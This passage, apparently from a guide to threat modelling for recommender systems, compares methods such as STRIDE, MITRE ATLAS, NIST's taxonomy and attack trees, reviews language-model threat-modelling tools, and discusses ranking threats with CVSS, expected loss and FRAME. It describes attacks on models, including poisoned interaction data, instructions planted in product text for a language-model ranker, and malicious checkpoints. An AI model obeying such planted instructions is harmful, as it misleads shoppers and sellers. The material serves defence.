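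Data lineage is a record of what went into each model: the log dates, data feeds, preprocessing code and encoder. It makes the cleanup described earlier much faster, though it doesn't block attacks. If the shop learns that a supplier's feed was false for a week in March, the record shows which checkpoints used that week's data and which older copy is clean. The record should also include the exact version of every library. NVIDIA identifies most of its Merlin fixes by code change, so a team that knows only that it uses Transformers4Rec can't tell whether it has them.

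These controls are harder to apply in a small company. If the tea shop has one engineer, nobody can approve her changes, and she would only learn to get round a rule that required approval. The shop can still have its systems copy every login, release and score change to an account she can't edit, and ask someone else to read those records once a month.

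## Which methods find these threats, and what do they miss?

A team with a diagram and a list of attackers still has to identify the threats. Published methods can help, but some require the team to know more beforehand than others. Five threats are useful for testing these methods: false co-visits, instructions in item text, membership inference, a malicious checkpoint that runs code when loaded, and coordinated blocking.

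### STRIDE, one element at a time

A team that applies STRIDE to each element of a data-flow diagram doesn't need to consider all six threat types for every element. The pairings of elements and threat types below come from *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, and the examples come from the tea shop.

| Element | Example | Threat types to consider |
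|---|---|---|
| Outside party | A seller | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Data flow | A click on its way to the log | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data store | The interaction log | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Process | The nightly training job | All six |

A small diagram with two outside parties, eight flows, two stores and three processes gives (2 × 2) + (8 × 3) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 6) = 52 questions. Two of them lead directly to the malicious checkpoint: could someone tamper with the checkpoint store, or gain extra rights through the program that loads the file? The question about tampering with the interaction log is less helpful, because an analyst may check who has the database password and overlook fake clicks.

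The results also depend on how the team draws the machine-learning model in the system diagram. Some earlier studies drew it as an outside party, which under STRIDE leaves only spoofing and repudiation to consider. In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi applied STRIDE to a healthcare system that learns from patients' sensors. They drew the place where finished models are kept as a data store, so they considered tampering and saw that an attacker could replace a model.

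They found 18 threats to the machine-learning parts of the system. Eight were specific to machine learning, including poisoning and membership inference. STRIDE probably only partly explains how these eight were found, since the pair also used attack lists from NIST and Microsoft.

To save work, the researchers skipped elements that interact only with others inside the same trust boundary. When four experts reviewed the results, one suggested adding rogue employees and another insider threats. If a team at ByteDance had taken the same shortcut, it could have overlooked an intern who interrupted a colleague's training jobs, because both worked inside the boundary.

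### Why untrained analysts miss attacks on models

In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Shostack writes that he wouldn't expect STRIDE to lead analysts to perturbation attacks unless they had special training. In a perturbation attack, someone changes an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong, as with the altered product photos. STRIDE's "tampering" category suggests changing a record without permission, but a seller is allowed to edit his own photo.

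Shostack thinks better diagrams would help. Microsoft had given the example of an attacker adding noise to an X-ray image, and said the attack needed no special privileges. When Shostack sketched the hospital's system, he noticed that the attacker would need permission to write to the image store, which makes the attack ordinary tampering. That requirement offers less protection to a shop, where every seller can write to the image store.

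*Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem more broadly. General methods contain decades of knowledge about attacks on ordinary software but little about attacks on models. For example, an analyst who doesn't know that a trained model retains information about its training data won't look for ways to extract that information. The newer methods are meant to supply this knowledge.

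### What the newer methods add

*STRIDE-AI*, by Mauri and Damiani, starts from the assets. It lists how each kind of machine-learning asset can fail, then the security properties it needs to prevent those failures, and finally the STRIDE threat that violates each property. For example, labelled training data fails if someone adds enough spurious examples, so it needs authenticity, which spoofing violates, and integrity, which tampering violates.

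The list of failures leads directly to false co-visits. The definition of integrity has the same weakness as "tampering", because it covers only changes and additions by *unauthorised* third parties. A team that read only this definition could wrongly conclude that the log was safe.

There is a similar gap for membership inference. Mauri and Damiani's definition of confidentiality covers this threat, because it requires that an observer learn no more about a training example than if a random one had replaced it. But their table of assets lists confidentiality for raw data and not for labelled training data, so a team using the table could miss the threat.

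*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is Microsoft's set of review questions and catalogue of attacks. One question is "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?", to which every recommender team must answer yes. Other questions cover how the team would attack its own data sources to harm a competitor, and whether it uses models built by others. The catalogue classes membership inference as a privacy issue, not a security issue, so a security team might leave it to colleagues who never see the catalogue.

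Shostack thinks the wording of these questions suits a review just before launch, when changes take more work, so he would rather ask early on, "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how will you know?" He also finds the questions about harm to customers too focused on Tay, the Microsoft chatbot, since three of the eight concern trolling or bad publicity. This focus is useful for a recommender because one of the three is about how the team handles well-formed but biased data from trolls, which is a good description of coordinated blocking.

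The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a US research group, divided a generic machine-learning system into nine components and listed 78 risks. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* covers the first version, from January 2020, and calls it "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool". Shostack found that some risks overlap, such as data confidentiality and data storage, and that the list mixes attacks with consequences. BIML's map of attacks also leaves out most attacks on infrastructure, so it doesn't help much with a file that runs code when loaded. In 2024, BIML published a separate analysis of large language models, which is also worth reading for a shop with a language-model ranker.

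MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting access, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A team can consider whether each technique would work on its own system. MITRE, a US non-profit, updates ATLAS often, so the team should record which version it used.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, revised in 2025, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning they target. A team can use it to check its list of threats for gaps, but it doesn't show where to look for those threats in the team's own system diagram.

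LINDDUN covers privacy. Its letters stand for linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance, though newer versions word some of these slightly differently. Detectability means that an outsider can tell whether data about someone exists, so membership inference fits under it. Non-repudiation is a threat in LINDDUN, although it is a goal in STRIDE. The tea shop wants proof of who changed a score weight, but Mira may not want anyone to be able to prove that she bought pregnancy tea.

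### An attack tree for item T

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and works backwards. Under OR, any one branch is enough, while under AND, the attacker needs every step. This is a small tree for a seller who wants more exposure:

```
GOAL: make item T appear in many feeds

OR  A. Mislead the next model with fake behaviour
         AND  get accounts or sessions that the log counts
         AND  pair T with items the audience likes
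         AND  avoid detection until retraining

OR  B. Mislead the current model through T's own page
         OR   imitate the text or photos of popular items
         OR   plant an instruction
                AND  T still gets past retrieval
                AND  a language model reads the text

OR  C. Change the system directly
         OR   get a malicious checkpoint loaded
         OR   overwrite T's embedding in the search index
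         OR   misuse the staff promotion switch

OR  D. Push rival items out
         AND  gather accounts that will block or report them
         AND  make those accounts resemble the rivals' audience
```

The tree helps the shop choose defences. To close branch A, the shop needs to stop only one of its three steps, but to close branch C it has to deal with all three options. The shop can also delete branches that don't apply, such as planted instructions if no language model reads its product pages.

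Deleting a branch takes some care. Mauri and Damiani drew a tree for an energy company that predicts equipment failures from sensor data. They deleted the branch in which an attacker adds false readings, because the sensors' data loggers sign each reading, but kept the branch in which an attacker changes the labels, because the company adds those later. The tea shop could have its app sign every click, which would rule out forged clicks but not insincere ones.

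Membership inference isn't in the tree because it doesn't help a seller get exposure. It needs its own tree, with a goal such as "find out what Mira bought". A tree contains only what the team thought of, so it works best after they have used one of the lists.

### How the methods compare

In this table, "Direct" means the method has a question or entry that clearly covers the threat. "Expert" means somebody has to connect the method to the threat, and "No" means the method gives no useful lead. The entries are judgements based on what each method contains, not the results of an experiment.

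| Method | False co-visits | Instructions in item text | Membership inference | Malicious checkpoint | Coordinated blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE per element | Expert | Expert | Expert | Direct | Expert |
| STRIDE-AI | Direct | Expert | Expert | Expert | Expert |
| Microsoft's questions (2019) | Direct | Expert | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| BIML's risks (2020) | Direct | Expert | Expert | No | Expert |
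| MITRE ATLAS | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Expert |
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | Direct | Direct | Direct | Expert | Expert |
| LINDDUN | No | No | Direct | No | No |
| Attack trees | Expert | Expert | Expert | Expert | Expert |

The older methods are weak at finding instructions in item text because they predate the use of language models to rank products. Coordinated blocking is hard for nearly all of them to find because it uses an ordinary button as intended. It counts as poisoning, but a team will only recognise it as such if they realise that blocks are training data.

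ATLAS and Microsoft's questions have the most direct entries, with four each, but neither is necessarily the best method overall. Neither is likely to reveal that the tea shop's search index has no access control, whereas a STRIDE session would probably uncover that within minutes.

### How many threats do people miss?

The most detailed figures come from Scandariato and colleagues, who had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to an online newspaper system over three years. In the first two years, ten teams used a catalogue of possible threats. Two experts decided which of these threats applied and marked the teams' reports.

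| Average per team, first two years | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct threats | 21.1 |
| Incorrect threats | 4.9 |
| Overlooked threats | 38.7 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% |
| Share of applicable threats found | 36% |

The teams therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the threats, even with a catalogue. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with some security controls and found 31% on average. Results varied widely between teams. In the first two years, the best team found 53 of 55 threats and the worst found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more time didn't find more threats, and the students didn't realise how much they had missed.

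A long list of machine-learning attacks could have the same problem. The table above shows whether a method contains a lead, but a team tired from answering dozens of questions may not follow it.

Changing how analysts go through the diagram doesn't clearly help. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, had 45 students apply STRIDE either to each element or to each interaction between elements. They found no significant difference in correctness or in correct threats per hour, but couldn't show that the variants were equivalent. The original experiment did find a difference in the share of threats identified, which the replication didn't measure.

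Professionals may make fewer outright mistakes. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), two industrial teams reported no incorrect threats. The team using STRIDE wrote down 27 threats, but 15 had too little information to judge. For example, the team agreed that someone could hack a phone but didn't discuss how. The other team used a variant, eSTRIDE, and wrote down 13 threats, all of them usable. Only one team used each method, so the difference could easily be due to the people.

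### Can a language model write the first draft?

The best result so far comes from *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, in which Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, on a practice banking app with 63 known flaws. ThreMoLIA uses GPT-5. An expert counted a flaw as found if at least one threat in ThreMoLIA's draft described the flaw or the condition that made it possible.

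| Tool and input | Known flaws covered |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool | 35 of 63 (56%) |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documents | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documents | 52 of 63 (83%) |
| The last two drafts combined | 58 of 63 (92%) |

Microsoft's tool, which is based on STRIDE, missed all ten flaws in the app's AI customer support, while the best ThreMoLIA drafts covered all ten. But the developers didn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored very well. The 92% also isn't comparable with the students' 36%, because one study used known flaws and the other used a catalogue of possible threats.

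*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) compared models' drafts for 100 Amazon cloud designs with threat models written by experts. The best model, GPT-4.1, matched 98.7% of the experts' STRIDE entries but only 49.9% of their entries from ATT&CK, MITRE's much longer catalogue of attacks on ordinary systems. The high STRIDE score is easy to misread, because STRIDE has only six categories and a draft that mentions all six will match nearly all the experts' STRIDE entries. The ATT&CK score is probably a better guide to whether a draft contains the specific attack a team needs to know about.

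Other tests are less encouraging. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 drafts from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two biometric login systems. A program scored the drafts by matching threats with similar wording. The tools did poorly overall, and worst on the threats experts had found. A tool's prompting mattered about as much as its model's reasoning ability. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models worked quickly and suggested some plausible threats that weren't on the list, but their drafts lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work.

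Small language models do worse. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight of them on sorting six mobile-network threats into STRIDE categories. None was reliable enough for the task, and extra training on security or telecoms texts didn't consistently help. Six threats is a very small test, though.

In *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*, Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026) had several LLMs discuss a system's privacy threats using a version of LINDDUN designed for groups. This could give more accurate and complete results than a single model. Models run locally sometimes did about as well as commercial ones, which is useful for a shop that doesn't want to send its system diagram to another company.

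Most of these tests used models well behind today's best, so a draft made today would probably miss less. None of the tests used a recommender, and the two with the highest scores measured what the drafts covered but didn't count false alarms. A team therefore can't tell from these results how much checking a draft will need.

Checking a draft threat model takes some knowledge of the subject. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* criticises a draft that a news site had published as a good example. The draft's list of assets mixed up things worth protecting, ways of attacking them and the resulting harm. Shostack considered it just credible enough to convince a non-expert. He sells threat-modelling courses, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his criticism of the list is easy to check and seems fair.

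### A combination for a recommender

No single method directly covers all five threats without some help from an expert, so it makes sense to use different methods on different parts of the system.

| Part of the recommender | Method | Who should be there |
|---|---|---|
| The whole diagram | STRIDE per element | The engineers who run the service |
| Interaction log and training set | Microsoft's questions, then STRIDE-AI's list of failures | A data scientist and a fraud investigator |
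| Product pages and language-model rankers | ATLAS and NIST entries on prompt injection and altered inputs | A machine-learning engineer and someone who deals with sellers |
| Recommendation lists and embeddings | LINDDUN, then NIST's privacy attacks | A privacy specialist |
| Checkpoints and outside libraries | STRIDE, then ATLAS entries on suppliers | The engineer who manages the training machines |
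| Ranking, blocks and reports | An attack tree for promotion and another for suppression | A moderator and whoever sets the score weights |

Marshall and colleagues note that security engineers and data scientists usually have different skills, and they wrote their questions partly to help the two groups talk to each other. A recommender team also needs people who deal with cheating every day. For example, a fraud investigator knows that sellers buy old accounts, even if she knows nothing about embeddings.

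The team should draw the diagram together, and each person should then write down threats alone before anyone sees a model's draft. Otherwise people may only edit the draft and not look for what it left out. The team can then run the model several times with different documents and combine the results, since two drafts together covered more of the banking app's flaws than either did alone. Somebody should then trace each suggested threat through the diagram and delete those that have no path.

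The tea shop can't assemble a group of specialists, but its engineer, its owner and the person who answers sellers' emails could cover most of the threats in the table in an afternoon or two. Outside help would be most useful for checkpoints and membership inference, because those three people are least likely to have seen either threat before.

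## How should the threats be ranked?

After a few sessions with these methods, a team may have fifty threats on its list and time to deal with only five. To choose, it must compare threats as different as fake clicks on a product and a malicious file that gives an attacker control of a server. The common approaches are fixed severity labels, grids of likelihood and impact, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and estimates of expected loss, and they can rank the same two threats in opposite orders.

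### Fixed severity labels

A fixed label is a severity assigned in advance to a whole type of flaw. Companies keep these labels in a *bug bar*, a table that engineers consult when someone reports a flaw. Microsoft's *Prioritize security issues* gives a leak of sensitive information as an example of a Critical flaw. It rates an outage as Important if there is no known workaround and Moderate if there is one.

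Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced an extension of the company's bug bar to AI. For privacy attacks and model theft, the severity rating depends on how sensitive the data or the model is.

| What the attacker can do | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
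| Infer a sensitive attribute of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Reconstruct a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Copy the model | Critical | Important | Low |

Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is, and it counts a flaw of this kind only if the attacker can be confident enough in what he infers. The membership test described earlier might not count, because only 8% of the people it flagged were members.

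Labels are quick to apply, and two engineers who look up the same flaw should get the same answer. They work fairly well for privacy, where the harm depends mostly on the data. But they reflect the priorities of the company that wrote them. Microsoft, which sells access to models, rates copying a confidential model as Critical. The tea shop would lose much less, because a copy of its recommender would soon go out of date.

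Poisoning is harder to rate. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues rated targeted poisoning Critical and indiscriminate poisoning Important. For a recommender, indiscriminate poisoning is usually more serious. A rival who makes everybody's recommendations worse does more harm than a seller who moves one kettle up two places. Marshall and colleagues' ratings make more sense for their own example, in which attackers get a security product to treat a competitor's antivirus software as malware.

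Microsoft's list of AI threats for bug triage includes poisoning but refers readers to the company's newer classification for severity levels. As of June 2026, the tables in that classification had no row for poisoned training data. Microsoft says the classification is incomplete and that it may classify other flaws at its discretion. A shop that adopted the tables would therefore have no severity level for poisoning, which is probably the attack it sees most often.

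In the tables, an injected instruction is Critical if it lets the attacker take another user's data or act on that user's behalf without a click, and Important if the user has to click something. An instruction in a product description that only moves a kettle to first place in the recommendations meets neither definition.

The tea shop could write its own bug bar, with labels that depend on the size of the effect. For example, it could call a flaw Critical if it lets one outsider change most customers' rows, and Moderate if it lets the outsider change only a few. The shop would still need a rough estimate of how often people try to exploit such flaws.

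### Grids and DREAD

A likelihood-impact grid is a simple way to rank threats. The team rates each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two ratings. For example, if the team gives bought engagement a 5 for likelihood and a 2 for impact, it scores 10. It would rank above a malicious checkpoint with a 1 for likelihood and a 5 for impact, which scores 5.

Filling in a grid takes minutes, and the disagreements that come up can be more useful than the scores. If an engineer rates the likelihood of coordinated blocking as 1 and a moderator rates it as 4, they probably have different attacks in mind, or the moderator has seen something the engineer hasn't.

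The scores are crude. A 5-by-5 grid has 25 cells but only 14 different products, so a list of fifty threats will contain many ties. A constant nuisance (5 × 1) gets the same score as a rare disaster (1 × 5). The ratings also only show order, so a threat rated 5 for likelihood is not necessarily five times as likely as one rated 1, but multiplying the ratings treats it that way.

DREAD adds up five ratings, each from 1 to 10, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Three of the five are about how easy the attack is, so the total is less thorough than the number of ratings suggests. This invented example compares a malicious checkpoint with a harmless prank in which a customer fills his own recommendation row with ladles.

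| Rating | Ladle prank | Malicious checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 1 | 10 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 3 |
| Exploitability | 10 | 3 |
| Affected users | 1 | 10 |
| Discoverability | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 29 |

The prank ranks higher because adding the scores lets its ease make up for its lack of harm. Multiplying likelihood by impact at least avoids this mistake.

Two of the ratings also work poorly for recommenders. Reproducibility is hard to judge when the model changes every night, because fake profiles that worked on Monday may not work on Tuesday. Discoverability adds very little information, because everybody already knows that recommenders learn from clicks.

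### CVSS and the block button

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The scores for the Merlin flaws come from this system. An analyst records how the attack works and what it damages, and a formula turns those entries into a score. CVSS covers only part of risk because it leaves out how often attacks happen.

CVE-2023-29218, a flaw in the recommender code that Twitter released in 2023, is a good test case for ranking threats. According to its entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, attackers lowered a target's reputation score by getting many accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report the target. This counted as a denial of service, according to the entry, and people exploited the flaw in March and April 2023.

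NIST, which runs the database, scored the flaw on 11 April 2023. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) records the score as 7.5, or High. CERT.hr's *CVE-2023-29218* divides it into 3.9 for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and 3.6 for its impact. For a flaw like this one, the formula adds the two parts and rounds up.

| Field | NIST's value | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Well, since the attackers need only the internet |
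| Attack complexity | Low | Pressing "block" is easy, but organising many accounts takes work |
| Privileges required | None | Each attacker needs an account, though anyone can open one |
| User interaction | None | Well, since the target doesn't have to do anything |
| Scope | Unchanged | Fairly well, since the effect stays inside Twitter |
| Confidentiality | None | Well, since nobody learns a secret |
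| Integrity | None | Poorly, since the reputation score now reflects a campaign |
| Availability | High | Poorly, since Twitter kept running and one account lost reach |

The CVSS score for coordinated blocking gets all of its impact from the availability field, which was designed for attacks that stop a service from working. The target of coordinated blocking can still log in and post but loses exposure, and CVSS has no field for lost exposure.

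Another analyst could reasonably score the same attack differently. She might decide that the attackers need ordinary user accounts (low privileges), that they slightly corrupt the ranking (low integrity impact), and that nothing becomes unavailable. With those values, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives 4.3, or Medium, so a team that fixes everything above 7 would leave the attack for later.

The fields also don't record how many blocks an attack uses or how long the harm lasts. Ten thousand blocks may do a great deal of harm while one does almost none, so the severity depends on how many accounts the attacker can afford. Even if Twitter closed every account involved, its ranking model could already have learned from their blocks.

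The hardest point to express is that honest users do exactly what attackers do. By 2 June 2023, the entry was marked "disputed" and included Twitter's position that letting people block and report, and letting this affect the ranking, is "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability".

Twitter had a point, because a recommender that ignores blocks from many independent users will keep showing the account to others who don't want it. No patch can remove only the dishonest blocks. But a deliberate feature can still be used to do harm, and Twitter didn't deny in its statement that the campaigns happened. As with the oolong fans, the useful decision is how much weight to give blocks from accounts that act together.

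The databases show some of the same difficulty. NIST did not assign the flaw a specific weakness type. Enginsight's *CVE-2023-29218* lists NIST's score of 7.5, which the dispute did not change, but no score from CISA or from MITRE, which maintains the CVE list.

Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2023-29218* lists an EPSS score of 0.003, which means an estimated 0.3% chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. The description on the same page says people already exploited it in 2023. The two don't strictly conflict, because EPSS only looks ahead. But coordinated blocks, like downloads of harmful checkpoints, look like ordinary use, so a low score is weak evidence that the attacks have stopped.

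CVSS works much better for the Merlin flaws, where a specific function runs code from a file and an update stops it. Even there, the scores can be misleading. The first flaw can give an attacker full control of a machine, but it scored 7.8, only slightly higher than the block button's score.

### Expected loss

An estimate of expected loss uses quantities in place of ratings:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × success rate × loss per success

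The table applies this to an imaginary marketplace, much larger than the tea shop. All the inputs are invented. An "insider change" is an employee's unauthorised edit to the score weights or training code. "Optimised fake profiles" are profiles an attacker has computed with gradients.

| Threat | Attempts per year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious checkpoint | 0.2 | 0.25 | $8 million | $400,000 |
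| Bought engagement | 400 | 0.25 | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| Insider change | 0.1 | 0.5 | $3 million | $150,000 |
| Coordinated blocking | 40 | 0.3 | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| Instructions in item text | 60 | 0.1 | $8,000 | $48,000 |
| Optimised fake profiles | 2 | 0.2 | $50,000 | $20,000 |

The checkpoint attack now ranks first, although the grid gave it half the score of bought engagement. In the table, attempts to buy engagement are 2,000 times as frequent as attempts at a checkpoint attack, but the grid reduced this ratio to 5. A successful checkpoint attack costs about 2,700 times as much as a successful purchase of clicks, but the grid reduced this ratio to 2.5. The grid reversed the order because it shrank the difference in cost more than the difference in frequency.

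A team that prefers a grid can avoid most of this problem by making each point on both scales stand for a factor of ten and adding the two ratings instead of multiplying them. Bought engagement succeeds about 100 times a year (10²) and costs roughly 10³ dollars each time, so its total is 5. The checkpoint attack succeeds about once in 20 years (roughly 10⁻¹ a year) and costs about 10⁷ dollars, so its total is 6. This method is as fast as an ordinary grid and ranks these two threats correctly.

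The operator can draw the inputs for common attacks from its own records. The fraud team can count the attempts it notices, and fake engagement is cheap enough to make hundreds of attempts a year plausible. The marketplace could estimate the success rate by using decoys like the tea shop's dummy kettle. The loss includes refunds, staff time and sales that go to the wrong seller.

For a rare attack with several steps, it helps to break the success rate into the probability of each step. For example, if there is a 50% chance that an engineer loads the malicious file and a 50% chance that the attacker then gets to something valuable before anyone notices, the attack has a 25% chance of success. An attack graph does this more systematically by mapping the routes an attacker could take from one component to the next. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real-world, Machine Learning Production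 Systems* (2023) describes an extension of MulVAL, a tool for generating such graphs, that covers attacks on machine-learning systems.

### When the inputs are guesses

The yearly rate of attempts with a malicious checkpoint is the most important number in the table and the least certain. If the rate is 0.05 (one attempt in 20 years) instead of 0.2 (one in five years), the expected loss falls to $100,000 and the checkpoint drops from first place to fourth.

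Experience won't quickly show which rate is right. If attempts happen at random, a marketplace has a 37% chance of going five years without one at the higher rate and a 78% chance at the lower rate. Five such years would therefore make the lower rate look somewhat more likely, but would be consistent with either. The marketplace could also have missed an attempt.

It is better to write down a range for each input. Suppose the team thinks each input for these two threats is probably within a factor of two of the figure in the table, except the number of checkpoint attempts, which could be off by a factor of four. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, would give ranges that are far too wide, because the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

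A *Monte Carlo simulation* deals with this by picking a random value from each range, calculating the loss, and repeating this thousands of times. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to produce a distribution of losses from attacks such as poisoning and evasion.

The results below follow directly from the example if each range covers 90% of the possibilities, the errors are independent, and being too high by some factor is as likely as being too low by the same factor.

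| Threat | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious checkpoint | $400,000 | $73,000 to $2.2 million |
| Bought engagement | $300,000 | $90,000 to $1 million |

There is only about a 59% chance that the checkpoint has the higher expected loss, so a report that simply listed it first would hide how uncertain the order is. The team can be much more confident that both threats rank above optimised fake profiles, and that is enough for most decisions.

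An average also doesn't show how losses vary from year to year. Bought engagement costs this marketplace about $300,000 every year, which it can plan for. The checkpoint costs nothing in most years but has about a 5% chance each year of causing an $8 million loss. If losing $5 million would bankrupt the company, it should probably rank the checkpoint first, even if the checkpoint's expected loss is lower.

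### FRAME: published success rates as inputs

Teams often don't know what success rate to enter for an attack on a model. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes taking the rates from research papers. The paper's system scores and ranks dozens of attacks on machine learning, and its users don't need to be experts in such attacks.

Somebody who knows the system answers a questionnaire with one type of attacker in mind, such as a seller. The questions cover how easily this attacker could change the training data, what he can learn from the outputs, and how bad various outcomes would be. ChatGPT rewrites the questions to suit the system. For an attack that happens entirely on computers, the calculation is:

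```
feasibility = the relevant answers (0 to 1) multiplied together,
              then put on a log scale and rescaled to 0–1
likelihood  = feasibility × success rate in published papers
risk        = likelihood × impact × 10, with a maximum of 10
```

If no paper matches the system exactly, FRAME uses less similar papers and gives them less weight. For attacks that can also be carried out physically, such as putting a sticker on a road sign, it calculates a second likelihood and combines it with the first. It sets the risk to zero when an attack needs something the attacker can't get, such as the model's numerical scores.

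Including feasibility improves on a fixed label, because the same attack can be easy for an employee and nearly impossible for a customer. But the formulas have problems that a team should know about before using them.

The clearest one is in the impact formula, where each severity is a number from 0 to 1:

printed: impact = (1 − severity₁) × (1 − severity₂) × …

According to the text below the formula, impact increases with the number and severity of the harms, but the formula makes it decrease. An attack with one harm of severity 0.9 gets an impact of 0.1, while one with a single harm of severity 0.2 gets 0.8. The formula was probably meant to be 1 minus the current product, which would give 0.9 and 0.2. The paper uses that form to combine the digital and physical likelihoods.

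An attack with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.9 has a risk of 6.3 under the probable formula and 0.7 under the printed one. The paper ranks the harms that system owners worried about near the top, so the software may well use the correct formula. Shapira and colleagues posted the preprint on 24 August 2025, and there is no sign of a published correction. Anyone building on it should first look for a newer version.

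FRAME rescales feasibility so that the highest value on the list becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, which causes a different problem. The next table shows three invented attacks before and after someone adds an impossible attack to the list. FRAME adds a tiny number to each value because zero has no logarithm, and the example uses one millionth.

| Attack | Feasibility before rescaling | Rescaled | Rescaled with the impossible attack on the list |
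|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a product page | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Add fake profiles | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Change the model's parameters | 0.005 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Impossible attack | 0 | (not listed) | 0 |

In the first ranking, changing the model's parameters has a feasibility of zero only because it is the hardest of three possible attacks. Its risk is therefore zero however much damage it would do. Adding to the list an attack that nobody can carry out raises the feasibility of changing the parameters to 0.65. The risk of one attack shouldn't depend on what else is on the list, and here it also depends on the size of the tiny number, which the paper doesn't give. A score of zero is correct when the least feasible attack really is impossible, but rare, disastrous attacks are the ones a team most needs to avoid scoring as zero risk.

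FRAME can also estimate the effect of a defence by multiplying the old risk by the attack's success rate with the defence in place. In one example, retraining a model on attack samples lowers the success rate to 30%, so a risk of 5.984 becomes 1.795. But the old risk already includes the old success rate, so this method makes the defence look better than it is. If the attack worked 60% of the time before and 30% afterwards, the risk should halve, but this method cuts it by 70%.

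### How well FRAME's tests support it

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems. Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire, and three experts on attacks against machine learning then rated the results together.

| System | FRAME's top threat | Its risk score | Experts' rating of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of product reviews | Rewriting a review until it ranks well | 5.98 | 9/10 |
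| Malware detection in email | Rewriting an email until it gets through | 7.48 | 9/10 |
| Traffic control in a mobile network | Poisoned data with a hidden trigger | 7.00 | 10/10 |
| Choice of product photos | Changing a photo until the shop selects it | 7.48 | 8/10 |
| Control of satellite beams | Varying the traffic until the model chooses badly | 7.39 | 10/10 |
| Relevance of products to a search | Rewriting a description until it ranks well | 5.98 | 8/10 |

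Half of these systems rank things for an online shop, so they are closely related to recommenders, though none chooses items based on a customer's own history. The top threat in all three shop systems is simple trial and error by an ordinary seller or reviewer, which encouragingly matches the evidence on real attackers.

The ratings are limited evidence for FRAME's ranking because the experts saw it before they judged it, and people tend to agree with a plausible list they are shown. Asking the experts to rank the threats first, then comparing the two lists, would have been a stronger test. The system owners likewise only said whether they agreed with the top five. Some lower rankings were also doubtful. In the search system, the experts gave the fifth threat, reconstructing the training data, an average of 2 out of 10 for relevance, although FRAME had rated its risk as low.

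The experts also suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring makes attacks with many queries harder. For a recommender, this number can determine whether an attack is practical.

The published success rates are the weakest part for a recommender. Of the papers in the dataset, 56% are about computer vision, 21% about cybersecurity and 23% about everything else. Shapira and colleagues don't say how many are about recommenders, but probably very few are. They searched for terms such as "evasion attack" together with a field, and recommendation was not one of the fields, although the main conference on recommenders was among the venues they accepted.

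FRAME would therefore often have to use success rates from attacks on image classifiers, where an attack either makes the model mislabel the picture or fails. In a recommender, success is a matter of degree. The attack with ten fake accounts described earlier got a book into the top 20 for about 1% of its target group. That could be a failure or a very good return on ten accounts, depending on the price of the book.

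The data are also somewhat noisy. ChatGPT extracted the attack records from the papers, and when Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in real conditions.

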